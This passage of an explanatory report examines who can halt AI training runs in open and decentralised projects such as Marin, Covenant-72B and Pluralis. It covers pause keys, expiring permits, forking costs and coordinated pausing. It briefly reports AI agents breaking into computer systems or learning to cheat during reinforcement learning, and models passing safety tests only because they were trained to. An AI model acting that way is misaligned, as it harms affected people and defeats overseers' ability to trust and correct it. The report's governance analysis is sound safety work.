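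A charter helps a dissenter. A BigScience member who thought the run had become irresponsible could have appealed to a principle that colleagues had already accepted and taken the matter to a working group with some standing to discuss it. At Marin, the same person would first have to persuade people that the project should consider the question at all. But a value such as responsibility does not specify which test result must stop training, so two conscientious members could disagree about the same checkpoint.

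The charter was also removed from the day-to-day operation of the machines. BLOOM trained on Jean Zay, a publicly funded French supercomputer, and a small engineering team managed the run. A thousand people could influence what went into the model, but in practice only those engineers and the public institutions that provided the computing could halt the run. BLOOM resembled Marin in this respect, with a state body in place of the foundation.

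### Olmo and Apertus

Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, knows of only two initiatives committed to truly open development, Marin and Ai2. Ai2 has published the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. Its chain of command is probably shorter than Marin's, because the people who train the model have the same employer as the managers who could order them to stop. Outsiders can examine the published materials afterwards and warn the team, as Soldaini of Ai2 did for Marin.

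A consortium of public institutions built Apertus, the Swiss national model. According to Mozilla, the consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Public bodies thus controlled both the project and the machines, and they answer to a government in a way that a private foundation does not. A minister or a parliament could in principle ask why a run was continuing, but this form of accountability is slow compared with a training run that lasts a few months.

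### Has an open project halted a run for safety?

Marin's engineers have shown that they will stop a run and discard work. The 32,000 steps they discarded over faulty data equaled one-sixth of the finished model's total training. But the reasons they give for stopping or restarting the 32-billion-parameter run are all technical. Huxiu's short history of earlier public projects, from BLOOM to Olmo, mentions system failures but no safety halts. A news article could easily leave out a safety halt, so this doesn't prove that no open project has ever made one.

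OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have both announced safety pauses. Marin has had fewer occasions to stop, so it would be unfair to infer that open projects care less about safety. The companies paused reinforcement learning after agents had broken into real computer systems or learned to cheat, and Marin has only recently begun reinforcement learning on a serious scale. Before Snowball, it concentrated on pretraining, during which a model takes no actions of its own.

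Attitudes could still make a halt harder. Someone who calls for one in an open project may be suspected of using safety as an excuse for secrecy. Recht, for example, blames the closing of AI research partly on "fantastical stories about sci-fi safety", though he also expects open models to become safer because more people can audit them. Holding back results may be even less popular. In *Meet Our Team*, Bushwick (2026) interviews Gonzalo Benegas, who builds DNA models at Open Athena and values the freedom to publish everything from the first day. "It just feels right to not hold off the results of experiments," he says. He has a good case for most experiments, but a team that feels this way will need a rule to follow when it has to withhold a result for a week.

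Marin's ability to stop a run will likely face its first real test in post-training, when the new model learns to act as an agent and authority is more scattered. Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford contributed substantially, Feuer reports. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, worked on coding and terminal agents, and one from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany taught the model to correct its mistakes. Open Athena can tell its own engineers to stop an experiment. It can also refuse outsiders' code or deny them its machines, but it can only ask them to stop if they are training a published checkpoint on their own chips.

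## Who can stop a run spread across many owners' computers?

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run occupied one cluster, and whoever controlled that cluster could stop it. Other projects train models over the internet on computers that belong to dozens or hundreds of separate owners, none of whom can switch off the others' machines. In most runs so far, though, one company has controlled something the run needed, such as the list of participants or a few layers of the model.

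### How separate owners train one model

Chips in a data centre exchange results at every training step over very fast connections. Ordinary internet links are thousands of times slower, so participants have to exchange results less often, compress them heavily, or both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI, the company behind the Templar project, did both while training a model with 72 billion parameters. Each round had five steps:

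1. Every participant started with the same copy of the model and trained it on their own share of the data for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
2. Their software worked out how far each weight had moved, kept the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, and rounded them coarsely. It carried most of what it left out into the next round. The resulting file was more than 146 times smaller than the full set of changes.
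3. The participant uploaded the file to online storage.
4. A program called the *validator* scored the uploads and selected up to 20 of them.
5. Every participant downloaded the selected files and applied their average, so that all of them had the same new model.

The last step is simple arithmetic:

new weights = old weights − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

Each Δ is one participant's compressed change (the old weights minus the newly trained ones), R is the number of participants selected, and α is a setting that stayed at 1 for most of the run. The exchange took about 70 seconds a round.

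The validator scores an update mainly by measuring the model's loss on a little text before and after applying it. If the update improves the model more on other data than on the data the validator assigned to that participant, the participant gets a negative score, because they may have copied someone else's work.

Under this method, every participant has a complete copy of the latest model. Agora, a system from the startup Pluralis Research, instead divides the model among participants. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven consecutive stages, with each contributor's machine holding one stage. Coordinating programs passed each piece of text through one machine per stage, and corrections travelled back along the same route. Several machines held copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they averaged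 5% of their weights to stop the copies drifting apart.

### Runs with and without a central coordinator

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In *distributed training*, a central organisation runs one job across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. That organisation can halt the job much as it would halt a run in one building. In *decentralised training*, a community supplies the computers and no central organisation coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had yet fully achieved this.

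They also point out that a network can be centralised in its algorithm, if all updates pass through one server, or in its operation, if an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. Engineers can remove the central server and still leave the organisation in charge, as in most of the runs below.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved only; up to 14 machines with eight chips each |
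| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips; at least 70 over the run, up to 20 a round |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Open to anyone with a suitable graphics card and connection; 330 machines over the run, about 60 at a time |

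By the rule of thumb used earlier for Marin, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of Marin's large run. Pluralis has since trained a 13-billion-parameter model, in September 2026, but only on 62 billion tokens as a test of new software, according to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*

### INTELLECT-1 and Psyche

INTELLECT-1 is the simplest case. The startup Prime Intellect organised the run and had to approve participants, so it could presumably have removed them or asked the owners of 14 machines to stop. It would then have had to rely on their goodwill not to continue training, because each had a full copy of the model.

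Nous Research's network, Psyche, puts the coordinator in a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger maintained by many computers). According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the contract stores the list of participants, supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data, and moves the run from one phase to the next. A run consists of short *epochs* of, for example, 500 steps. Before each epoch, the contract waits until a minimum number of participants have connected. They download the model, train it and check that the others are active, and some save a checkpoint at the end. If too many leave during an epoch, the contract ends it early and waits until enough participants are connected again.

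Participants can therefore pause a Psyche run by leaving, if nobody replaces them. The powers of a run's owner are less clear. *Democratizing AI* describes these automatic pauses but does not identify anyone who may order one or change the contract.

In practice Nous Research had a good deal of control over Consilience, because it chose what to train and participants needed its approval. It had planned to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, and the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion. Nous declared the run a successful demonstration in *The Next Phase of Psyche* and turned the network to several new models. A participant who disagreed and had enough chips could have downloaded the latest checkpoint and continued training alone.

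### Covenant-72B and the power to pay

Covenant AI let anyone with the hardware join its training run without approval. Participants earned tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. The company set the rewards so that the run always had spare participants. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates and the validator used about 17 of them, so a small walkout would probably have made little difference.

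The easiest place to halt the run would be the validator, because the official model would stop changing if the validator selected no updates. Lidin and colleagues do not say who operated the validator, but someone was clearly adjusting the run as it went. When fewer participants joined than expected, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was held flat for 13,500 steps instead of falling as planned. When progress later slowed, α was lowered from 1 to 0.65. All participants had to use the same settings to keep their copies identical. A team that can get everyone to adopt a new setting can probably also get them to pause, at least while they are willing and their pay depends on following the official run.

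In April 2026 Covenant AI fell out with Bittensor over who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the company was leaving and that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding the real authority. Among other things, Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported Steeves's reply that he had no ability to do so. Steeves said that he had sold some of his holdings in those projects and that this changed their payments just as anyone else's trades would.

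Even on Steeves's account, a large investor can sell without anyone's permission and reduce what participants earn. That could slow a dangerous run if participants are there for the money. But it is a poor way to make a safety decision, because an investor may sell for any reason, and participants who care more about the model than the pay can stay.

### The switch that Pluralis kept

Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but they also write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis had several ways to stop it:

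- A single server, the Authorizer, admitted every machine after checking its hardware, its connection, its owner's account and whether its software was unmodified.
- The Authorizer gave each machine a short-lived credential, which other machines checked before connecting. Pluralis could expel a machine by declining to renew its credential.
- Only Pluralis machines held the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the model's 32 main layers.
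- Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages that kept the copies of each stage together.

If Pluralis had switched off its own machines, the contributors could not have continued the run, because more than a third of the model would have been missing even if they pooled everything they had. The contributors could not have stopped the run by leaving, because Pluralis kept four of its own machines in each of the five middle stages and could have continued more slowly without them.

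To stop the run, a walkout would also have had to discourage newcomers from replacing those who left. During the run, 612 clients asked to join, but only 208 ever got in, mostly because the network was full. Near step 40,000, many contributors' machines dropped out at once, for reasons the report does not give. The training loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

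Pluralis changed the design for its September run. According to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, machines now pass work directly to one another but find one another through a central directory on the company's infrastructure. They check it about every 30 seconds, so Pluralis could probably stall a run by shutting the directory down.

Pluralis Research's *Overview* says training should continue at a lower speed if a government revokes cloud-computing contracts at short notice. Pluralis reasonably wants a public good to survive political interference, but a network that can keep training despite an unjustified order to stop can also do so when the order is justified.

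### Long's no-off problem

Alexander Long of Pluralis, a co-author of the Agora report, described this danger in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), before the company's public runs. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but he argues that a model on a decentralised network keeps operating as long as the remaining machines can hold all of it. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time. He calls this the "no-off problem".

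Paying participants makes a run harder to stop. Long wants participants to own shares of the model in proportion to the computing they contribute. If the model became valuable, they would have a reason to stay, and newcomers would have a reason to replace anyone who left. He also considers the possibility that a model capable enough to influence people could itself attract more computers to the network. In his design nobody can extract the full weights, so no participant could take a copy and remove its safeguards. This restriction would also make the value of everyone's share depend on keeping the network running.

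The method of checking work matters because outsiders might try to stop a run by submitting bad work. Suppose participants must put down a deposit, and checkers repeat only a sample of their calculations. A government that considered the run dangerous could join repeatedly, submit harmful updates and accept the loss of its deposits until training failed. If the network could check every update almost perfectly and with little computation, it would reject the harmful ones. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting communications.

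Sabotage might stop a run today, because current checks are far from perfect. Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem, partly because two identical chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Checkers have to accept a range of answers, and a patient saboteur could stay within it. Covenant's validator would catch clumsier attempts, and the software limits how much any one update can change the model. Sabotage would also be a bad safety measure. Honest participants could return to an earlier checkpoint, as Marin's engineers did after their loss spikes, and a vandal could sabotage a harmless run in the same way.

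None of the four runs fully meets Long's conditions. Pluralis-8B had an operator who could stop the run, and its contributors earned points on a leaderboard, according to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*. Participants in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had to be approved. Covenant-72B comes closest. Anyone could join, participants were paid, and each had a full copy of the model on their machines, but the run still relied on a validator to produce an agreed version.

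The models are also well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Long expects paid networks to grow far larger. He estimates that Bitcoin's machines drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. This is good evidence that pay can attract a lot of hardware, but Bitcoin's machines don't need to exchange large files with one another. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest technology companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any improvement in decentralised training themselves. For now, the no-off problem is a reason to design a way of stopping runs early on, while operators still have the power to add one.

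### A pause key held by several parties

A *pause key* lets its holder pause a run by sending the coordinating software a digitally signed order. Blockchain companies already use such keys to stop withdrawals in an emergency. OP Labs' *Calling psp executor to pause* describes how the company and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase each keep a pause order signed in advance, which authorised staff at either company can use without waiting for the other. An AI project could, for example, give keys to its operator, a university and a public safety institute.

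The project would have to decide how many keyholders must agree to a pause. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others. If any one of them can order a pause, the chance that enough keyholders respond in that hour is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. If three must sign, it falls to 94%, and if all five must sign, to 33%. It makes sense to let one person pause the run and require several to restart it. A single keyholder could then stop the run by mistake or out of spite, so the pause should lapse after a day or two unless others confirm it.

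This arrangement works well even when some keyholders are absent, and participants don't need to be present at all. Keyholders must be identified, because one person might otherwise secretly hold several keys, but participants can remain anonymous. Even named keyholders may not be independent. Three people share the keys for upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled them, a claim Steeves did not address in his reply. If participants are paid, the order should stop their payments as well as the training, or they will have a reason to look for a way around it.

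### Votes by participants

A vote among the participants seems fairer because they supply the computers, but it is hard to decide who should get a vote. Open-source projects can hold votes because they know who their maintainers are, but Lidin and colleagues could only count Covenant's participants by network identity, and those identities can change owners. With one vote per identity, an anonymous participant could gain extra votes by registering many times. Votes in proportion to computing power would avoid that but favour the operator. In Pluralis-8B, for example, only Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which supplied 30% of the pooled computing power.

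Absent participants are also a serious problem for any vote on whether to stop a run. Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in a little over a month, for about 60 places. If silence counts as consent, people who have left help keep a dangerous run going, but if it counts as a vote to stop, ordinary turnover could halt a safe one.

Paid participants would be voting on their own income, and under Long's ownership scheme those with the most to lose from a pause would probably have the most influence. The people a dangerous model might harm would have no vote unless the project gave them one. An emergency would need a quicker method than a vote, but participants could sensibly vote in advance on which test result should trigger a pause, while they have time to argue and nobody yet knows whose income is at stake.

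### Permission that expires

A project can also make stopping the default by giving the run permission to continue for a fixed period and halting it unless someone renews that permission. Agora's short-lived credentials already work this way for individual machines, and an operator could stop a whole run by refusing to renew any of them. Psyche's epochs would be natural times for renewal, because the run already waits there for enough participants to connect.

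The length of a permit determines how much training can happen after a decision to stop. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or nearly 15 billion a day. With a 24-hour permit, the run could have completed up to another 3% of its total training before the permit expired. A shorter permit would reduce that amount but make it more likely that a holiday or network failure would stop the run by accident. The people who renew the permit might also start doing so automatically, so the project should require them to look at recent safety tests each time.

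A permit that expires is the best way to handle the disappearance of the people responsible for a run, because the run stops if they don't renew it. It also works on anonymous participants, since nobody has to find them or persuade them to leave. Paid participants will generally comply if the network pays only for work done under a valid permit.

All of this depends on participants needing something the permit controls. Agora's contributors needed the layers on Pluralis's machines. Covenant's participants had the complete model, and anyone with a full copy can delete the expiry check from their own software. Anyone who did this would lose their pay and their place in the official run but could use the model to start another run.

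## What does a pause achieve when anyone can copy the work?

Anyone with a full copy of a model and enough chips can keep training it, whatever the original team decides. This independent continuation is called a *fork*. If the team paused because the latest public checkpoint can already do something dangerous, a fork hardly matters, because anyone who downloaded that checkpoint can use it without further training. A pause prompted by what the model might learn in the coming weeks does delay that learning, but only until someone else finishes the run.

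### What a successor needs

Anyone else who wanted to finish a halted Marin run would need the weights, the optimizer state, the data in a suitable order, the computing power and the skill. Marin gives away most of these.

Open Athena says Marin provides training checkpoints, but did not say in its announcement of the 535-billion-parameter run how soon they would be published. Once checkpoints are public, the project can't control where copies end up. For example, a Hugging Face user outside the project keeps an archive copy of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model.

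The *optimizer state* is the optimizer's record of recent updates to each weight. A run restarted without it is unsteady for a while. MarinFold, a sister project that builds protein models, publishes its original checkpoints "for training restart", according to Marin's page for one experiment, so a successor there could resume exactly where the team stopped.

The data is just as accessible, because the list of sources, the processing code and the experiments are public. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin started with 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and benchmark answers, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each kind of text. Marin's code calculates the order of the documents from a formula, so a successor could work out which ones came next, though any good mixture of text would do.

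Skill is harder to copy, but a successor would get much of it from the existing project. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run needed only one full-time engineer, and its code and failed experiments are public. Feuer says GitHub and Discord hold everything needed to reproduce Snowball. Open Athena also offers a program that answers questions about the project's records.

Other projects differ mainly in what they release during a run. BigScience published BLOOM's logs live and its intermediate checkpoints later. Covenant-72B's participants had the current weights on their own machines throughout, while Pluralis kept more than a third of its model's layers to itself. Computing power is the only thing that none of these projects can share by publishing it.

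### The price of finishing a halted run

If Marin had halted its largest run at 60% of the planned 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations and published the checkpoint from that point, anyone continuing the run would have had about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations left to do.

Each of Marin's chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports that 21.5% of that speed went into useful training arithmetic. The calculation is then:

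useful speed = 0.215 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip

chip time = 1.04 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 540,000 chip-hours

The number of chips determines how long this takes. Each training step covered the work of eleven racks. A full rack has 72 chips, but Wojdyla explains that the supplier guarantees only 64 working chips a rack, or 704 in total. The job takes 32 days with 704 chips and would take 28 with all 792. The 704 figure also fits Dial's schedule, since that many chips at this speed would complete the whole run in his planned 80 days. If the successor needed the same 25 days of preparation as Marin, it would finish about eight weeks after the halt.

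Rental prices vary, and the best available guide is the price of an older chip, Nvidia's H100. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay by Nathan Lambert, puts about 100 H100s at roughly $10,000 a day, or about $4 per chip-hour. Marin's chips are about two and a half times as fast. The rest of the run would cost $2.1 million at $4 per chip-hour, or $5.4 million if the price rose in line with speed, to about $10.

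A well-funded start-up, a foundation, a large university consortium or almost any government could pay that. A wealthy criminal group could too, but it would have to rent hundreds of closely linked chips from a cloud company without attracting attention. The model doesn't fit on ordinary hardware. Wojdyla calculates that training a model of this size with Adam, a common optimizer, takes almost 8 tebibytes of memory, more than 40 times what one of these chips holds. Marin's run probably needs less, because it uses an optimizer that takes less memory for most of its weights.

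The successor could also spend less by finishing early and accepting a somewhat weaker model. Marin's learning rate falls steadily during the run and would still be at about 43% of its peak when the team halted, but the successor could lower it faster from there.

A successor could also choose different data. Marin trained the last sixth of its 32-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint. The second time, it shuffled the data better, used cleaner mathematics data and added some Python code. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29% to 43%. A successor could also add material on hacking or virology, and the original team would have no say. The resulting model could therefore be more dangerous than the one the original team paused.

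### Making a halted run harder to continue

A project can make forking more expensive by publishing less during the run. If Marin published every checkpoint three weeks late and halted an 80-day run on day 48, at 60% complete, the latest checkpoint available to outsiders would be from day 27, when the run was 34% complete.

| What outsiders have at the halt | Chip-hours needed to finish | Cost at $4 to $10 an hour |
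|---|---|---|
| The current checkpoint | 540,000 | $2.1–5.4 million |
| A checkpoint three weeks old | 890,000 | $3.6–8.9 million |
| Code and data, but no checkpoint | 1,340,000 | $5.4–13.4 million |

These sums wouldn't stop a determined company. Even keeping back every checkpoint only multiplies the cost by two and a half, because the successor still has the recipe. The better reason for a delay is that it gives the team three weeks to test each checkpoint before outsiders have it, so the team may be able to withhold a dangerous one. But outside researchers would always be working on an old model and couldn't check the team's claims about the current one. The code, the loss curve and the discussion could still be published live.

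Withholding the optimizer state achieves very little. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model needed only about 10 billion tokens to recover from its restart with QK-Norm. Training the larger model on that many tokens would take about 700 chip-hours, or a few thousand dollars. A model of a different design might recover more slowly, but the cost would have to rise a hundredfold to matter. Withholding the state would also prevent honest researchers from replaying the run exactly.

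In a *staged release*, a checkpoint goes first to a few trusted testers, then to registered researchers and finally to everyone. This gives people looking for dangers a head start over people who want to exploit them. But somebody has to choose the testers, which is awkward for a project that promises to accept help from anyone. A single leak also ends the stage early.

A licence could forbid anyone to continue training a halted checkpoint. Licences do little to stop criminals, but a successor that can rent 700 chips is likely to be an organisation that can be found and has something to lose in court. The restriction would have to be in place before the halt, because people who already hold a copy under a permissive licence can keep using it. NVIDIA lists Marin's 8-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Marin would also have to stop calling its models open source,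 because its definition of the term excludes restrictive licences.

Of these measures, a short delay gives the most protection relative to the openness lost. A project could delay only checkpoints, and only once a model approached an agreed level of capability.

### Checking from outside that a run has stopped

Openness also makes a halt easier to believe. In August, outsiders learned how far OpenAI had halted its training only when the company told them. Hall describes how anyone can follow Marin's run on a live dashboard, in its published measurements and on GitHub. They would see almost at once if training stopped. A rival deciding whether to stop as well could check that evidence instead of relying on a press release.

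A live chart shows only what the team chooses to send. A dishonest team could invent the numbers, but published checkpoints make this risky. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) promised in *Levanter* that Marin's training software would reproduce runs exactly, so an auditor could start from one checkpoint, rerun the next hundred steps and compare the result with the published record. For Marin's large model, that would take about 330 chip-hours, although the auditor would need access to several racks. The promise predates Marin's move to Nvidia chips, so the auditor might have to tolerate small differences.

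Replaying old training steps can't rule out a secret second run on other machines. To check for one, rivals would have to ask whoever owns the chips. CoreWeave, for instance, could confirm that Marin's racks were idle or doing other work.

The measurements that prove that training has stopped contain no weights, so a project could keep them public while withholding the checkpoints. If an auditor needed to replay part of the run, the project could share the relevant files privately.

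### Four versions of a coordinated pause

A pause by one developer achieves more if others join it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for the developers of the most capable models. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers receive a warning and do the same. Work resumes only after the failure has been investigated, safeguards are in place, and the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

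The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
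| Mutual auditor | One auditor shared by all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because a developer can ignore public pressure when enough money or prestige is at stake. They find the mutual auditor especially promising as a compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and want governments to require pauses eventually.

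At first glance, an open project fits the scheme surprisingly well. The voluntary version depends on developers publishing their test results so that the wider research community can comment, and Marin already does this with its experiments. Public records would also help with a form of cheating that worries Alaga and Schuett, in which a leading developer announces a false alarm to slow its competitors.

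But the scheme also requires developers to restrict access to similar models already in use and to stop publishing related research. Because nobody can recall public weights, Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not open-source frontier models, though they consider most other open releases valuable. Marin could therefore take part while its models were too weak to need the scheme, but it would have to give up open development to remain in the scheme once they were strong enough to need it.

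Their suggestion about cloud companies may be more useful to an open project. Providers could change their terms to deny customers computing for work covered by a pause. A successor to Marin's run would need several racks of linked chips for a month, so a refusal by the few companies that rent them could stop a fork even after the weights had spread. A refusal would work less well against a government, or a company with its own data centre.

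Competition law is a further obstacle. Lawfare warned in 2026 that an American court would treat a coordinated pause as illegal in itself if it saw the pause as an agreement to restrict output. The risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make independent commitments without discussing them, or communicate through an auditor. A public halt might reduce the risk, since rivals could see it and respond without private contact.

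### Pacing the frontier, and open evidence about risk

Such ideas gained support in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called to "pace the frontier". *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) attributes his call to a concern that safety work is falling behind capabilities.

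Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants to go further, through a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, with "radical" transparency about the work (summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

These appeals are aimed mainly at the leading companies. If those companies slowed down and open projects did not, the open projects would eventually reach the capabilities that had caused the alarm. An agreement could leave Marin out for a while, but no longer than it would take Marin to catch up.

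Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, thinks the talk of verification is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a safety test only because it was trained to pass. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

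Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could join the argument over standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that some secrets will remain. For example, METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

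A project that halts a run has a strong reason to publish why. It could withhold the checkpoint but explain which tests the model failed and how it ran them, provided the details wouldn't help an attacker. Marin currently publishes almost everything a successor would need, but its documented evaluations provide no evidence about dangerous capabilities. Openness alone won't produce that evidence, which is the first thing Cotra demands.

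### Why a public project might keep going

A team that knows others can finish its run may see little point in stopping. Only that team would be set back by the halt, and somebody less careful would get the model anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, and the argument is stronger when a competitor can start from the paused team's own checkpoint.

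If Marin had left its 704 chips idle for three weeks, it would have wasted about 355,000 chip-hours, worth $1.4 million to $3.5 million at the same prices and equal to two-thirds of the computing a successor would need to finish the run. A donor might not offer the time again. Marin had also published a forecast and a completion date, so everyone would have noticed if it missed them. Alaga and Schuett repeat advice from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues that developers should plan other work for their chips in case of a pause and avoid promising release dates. Marin could do both without becoming less open.

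Dial's account of the project's aims suggests that Marin could stop more easily than a company could. He says a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best available, while a model meant only to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality falls. Marin's model is the second kind. A version that arrived a month late, or was trained on fewer tokens, would still be useful to researchers.

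Someone else is also less likely to finish the run than people claim. A fork needs several million dollars, a suitable cluster and a group that wants this particular model despite a public warning about it. Many people could meet one of those conditions, but far fewer could meet all three, and those who did would start weeks behind.

### How much time a delay buys

Those weeks are useful if defenders can use them to prepare. Open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's new capability, a delay Lambert called a "total blessing" in his April essay for Interconnects. It lets people observe the strongest models and repair weaknesses before the capability spreads, while open research continues. He also argued that an attacker needs good tools around the model and expensive chips to run it, as well as the weights.

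He was writing about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that only a few partners could use. By early autumn he thought an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the same level, and he saw little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start.

A rush of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it. He also cited an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which Lambert took as evidence that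 finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

By his dating, GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That is just under the low end of his range, although Anthropic had the model internally for some time before the announcement. If the gap for hacking skills is already that short, an extra eight weeks would give defenders around 40% more time, which could be enough to fix many serious flaws and distribute the patches.

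Only a project near the front of open model development can provide those weeks. Halting Snowball would have withheld very little that an attacker could not download elsewhere.

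## What stopping rules does open-source software offer?

Open-source software projects settled long ago who may block a change that other contributors want, and many publish their rules. These rules cover questions that Marin's guidelines leave open, such as how long one person's objection lasts and who can overrule it, though nobody wrote them with training runs in mind.

### Leaders, councils and delegates

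Many projects start with a single leader. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, had the final say over it as "Benevolent Dictator for Life" until he stepped down in July 2018. Such leaders have less power than the title suggests, because anyone who dislikes their decisions can fork the project. *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a guide to how open-source projects govern themselves, compares the leader to a king whose subjects can copy the entire kingdom and move there. Forking is a weaker check in a project like Marin, where finishing a large run elsewhere would cost millions. A single leader can order a halt quickly, but only when available, and Marin's founder was away for the launch of its largest run.

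Python replaced van Rossum with an elected council of five. Under Python's *PEP 13* (2018), the council decides by a strict majority of the members who vote, and anyone with a conflict of interest must abstain. At most two members may work for the same employer. The core team, the volunteers who manage Python, can remove a member or the whole council by a two-thirds vote that lasts two weeks. The employer limit would matter at Marin, because Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. A five-person safety council there would need at least three members from outside Open Athena.

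The constitution of Debian (2022), a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, spreads authority more widely. Each year, developers elect a leader who can make urgent decisions and appoint delegates for tasks such as managing releases. The leader may replace delegates, but can't overturn decisions they have already made or make the job conditional on deciding a certain way. Under a similar rule, a safety officer could halt a training run and the project's leader couldn't overturn that decision, though the officer might lose the job afterwards.

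Debian's developers can override the leader or a delegate by a general vote. This normally takes about a month, with at least two weeks of discussion and two of voting, and an 80-day training run would complete a third of its training in that time. So the constitution also provides a quick hold. A resolution to override a decision can suspend it immediately if enough developers sponsor it:

sponsors needed = √(number of developers), up to a maximum of 10

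A project with ten developers, the size of Marin's full-time staff, would need four of them to suspend a decision. The project's developers then vote immediately, with no minimum turnout, on whether the decision stays suspended until the full vote.

Debian can't require anyone to do work for the project, but members must not work against decisions properly made under its rules. If a training project had the same rule, an engineer who disagreed with a halt could refuse to stop the run but could not restart it after someone else stopped it. The project would need more than one person able to stop the run.

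### Apache's veto, and where it ends

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, has different rules for changing code and for releasing it. Each project has a management committee whose members have binding votes. Any member can veto a code change by voting −1, but the veto counts only if they give a technical justification, for example that the change would open a security hole. Nobody can override a valid veto, which stands until the member withdraws it.

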